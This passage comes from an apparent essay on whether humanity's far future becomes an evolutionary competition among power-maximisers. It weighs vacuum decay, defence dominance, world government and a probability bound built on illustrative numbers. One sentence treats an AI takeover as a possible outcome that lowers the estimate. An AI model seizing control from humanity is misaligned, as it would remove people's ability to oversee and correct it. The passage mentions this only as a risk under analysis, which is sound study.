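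Even perfect defence against theft might not protect against vacuum decay. Physicists have suggested that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a disturbance could create a bubble of more stable space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter gives about a 40% chance that someone could cause this deliberately, based on second-hand reports of what well-informed people think. Vacuum decay would not count against defence dominance as the commenter defines it, because nobody would gain resources from it. But a small group could use it to threaten everyone else, and the only protection might be to police every inhabited system. That would require a common authority, which strong defences were supposed to make unnecessary.

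Strong defences can also protect abusive regimes. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk argues that a universe where defence dominates may need very strong government, because nobody could fight a just war against a regime that tortured its inhabitants. North Korea's neighbours already face a milder version of this problem. For anyone who thinks great suffering could outweigh a lot of happiness, a future of impregnable star systems might be worse than one in which outsiders could sometimes intervene. The commenter adds that settlers may be impossible to call back in either case, so good rules must be in place before the first launch.

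### How likely is it that none of the safeguards appears?

Assadi combines defence with his other two conditions to get a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Let W mean that there is no world government, C that there is no strong coordination without one, and D that there is no strong defence advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(W) × P(C, given W) × P(D, given W and C).

If each of the three probabilities is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%, though Assadi doesn't recommend any particular numbers. He wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires some confident beliefs about the far future.

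Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, and those failures may be related. States that distrust one another too much to form a world government may also be bad at keeping treaties. If the chance of no strong coordination in such a world is 80% instead of 50%, the minimum rises to 20%. But a low minimum does not require extreme confidence in any one safeguard. Someone who thought each safeguard had a 78% chance of appearing, even if the ones before it had failed, would get a minimum of about 1%.

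The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI long enough to have such a future. Assadi says to reduce the result to account for the chance that it doesn't. With a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the 12.5% becomes 10%.

The result is a minimum only if, as Assadi assumes, a world with none of the safeguards cannot escape an evolutionary future. If such a world has a 20% chance of escaping, those worlds contribute 10 percentage points instead of 12.5. But the formula leaves out worlds where a safeguard exists and fails. If the remaining 87.5% of cases still have a 20% chance of an evolutionary future, they add 17.5 points, for a total of 27.5%. On these made-up numbers, most of the danger comes from worlds with a world government, strong coordination or strong defences.

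Assadi says that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future, but would not guarantee it. Its leaders might encourage the competition they could have stopped, or fail to foresee the results of their choices. He also sets aside the problem, raised by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, that competition could start again whenever a civilisation met one from another planet. Carlsmith accepts that a civilisation that had restrained its own power-maximisers might lose to alien ones, but he guesses that life is so rare that there may be no one else within reach.

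Strong defence can also arrive too late. If the expansion of the universe eventually separates the galaxy groups, no group will be able to attack another. But by then, tens of billions of years of competition will have determined who lives in each group and what they want. If power-maximisers own 90% of the stars at that point, the separation will protect those stars as well as the other 10%.
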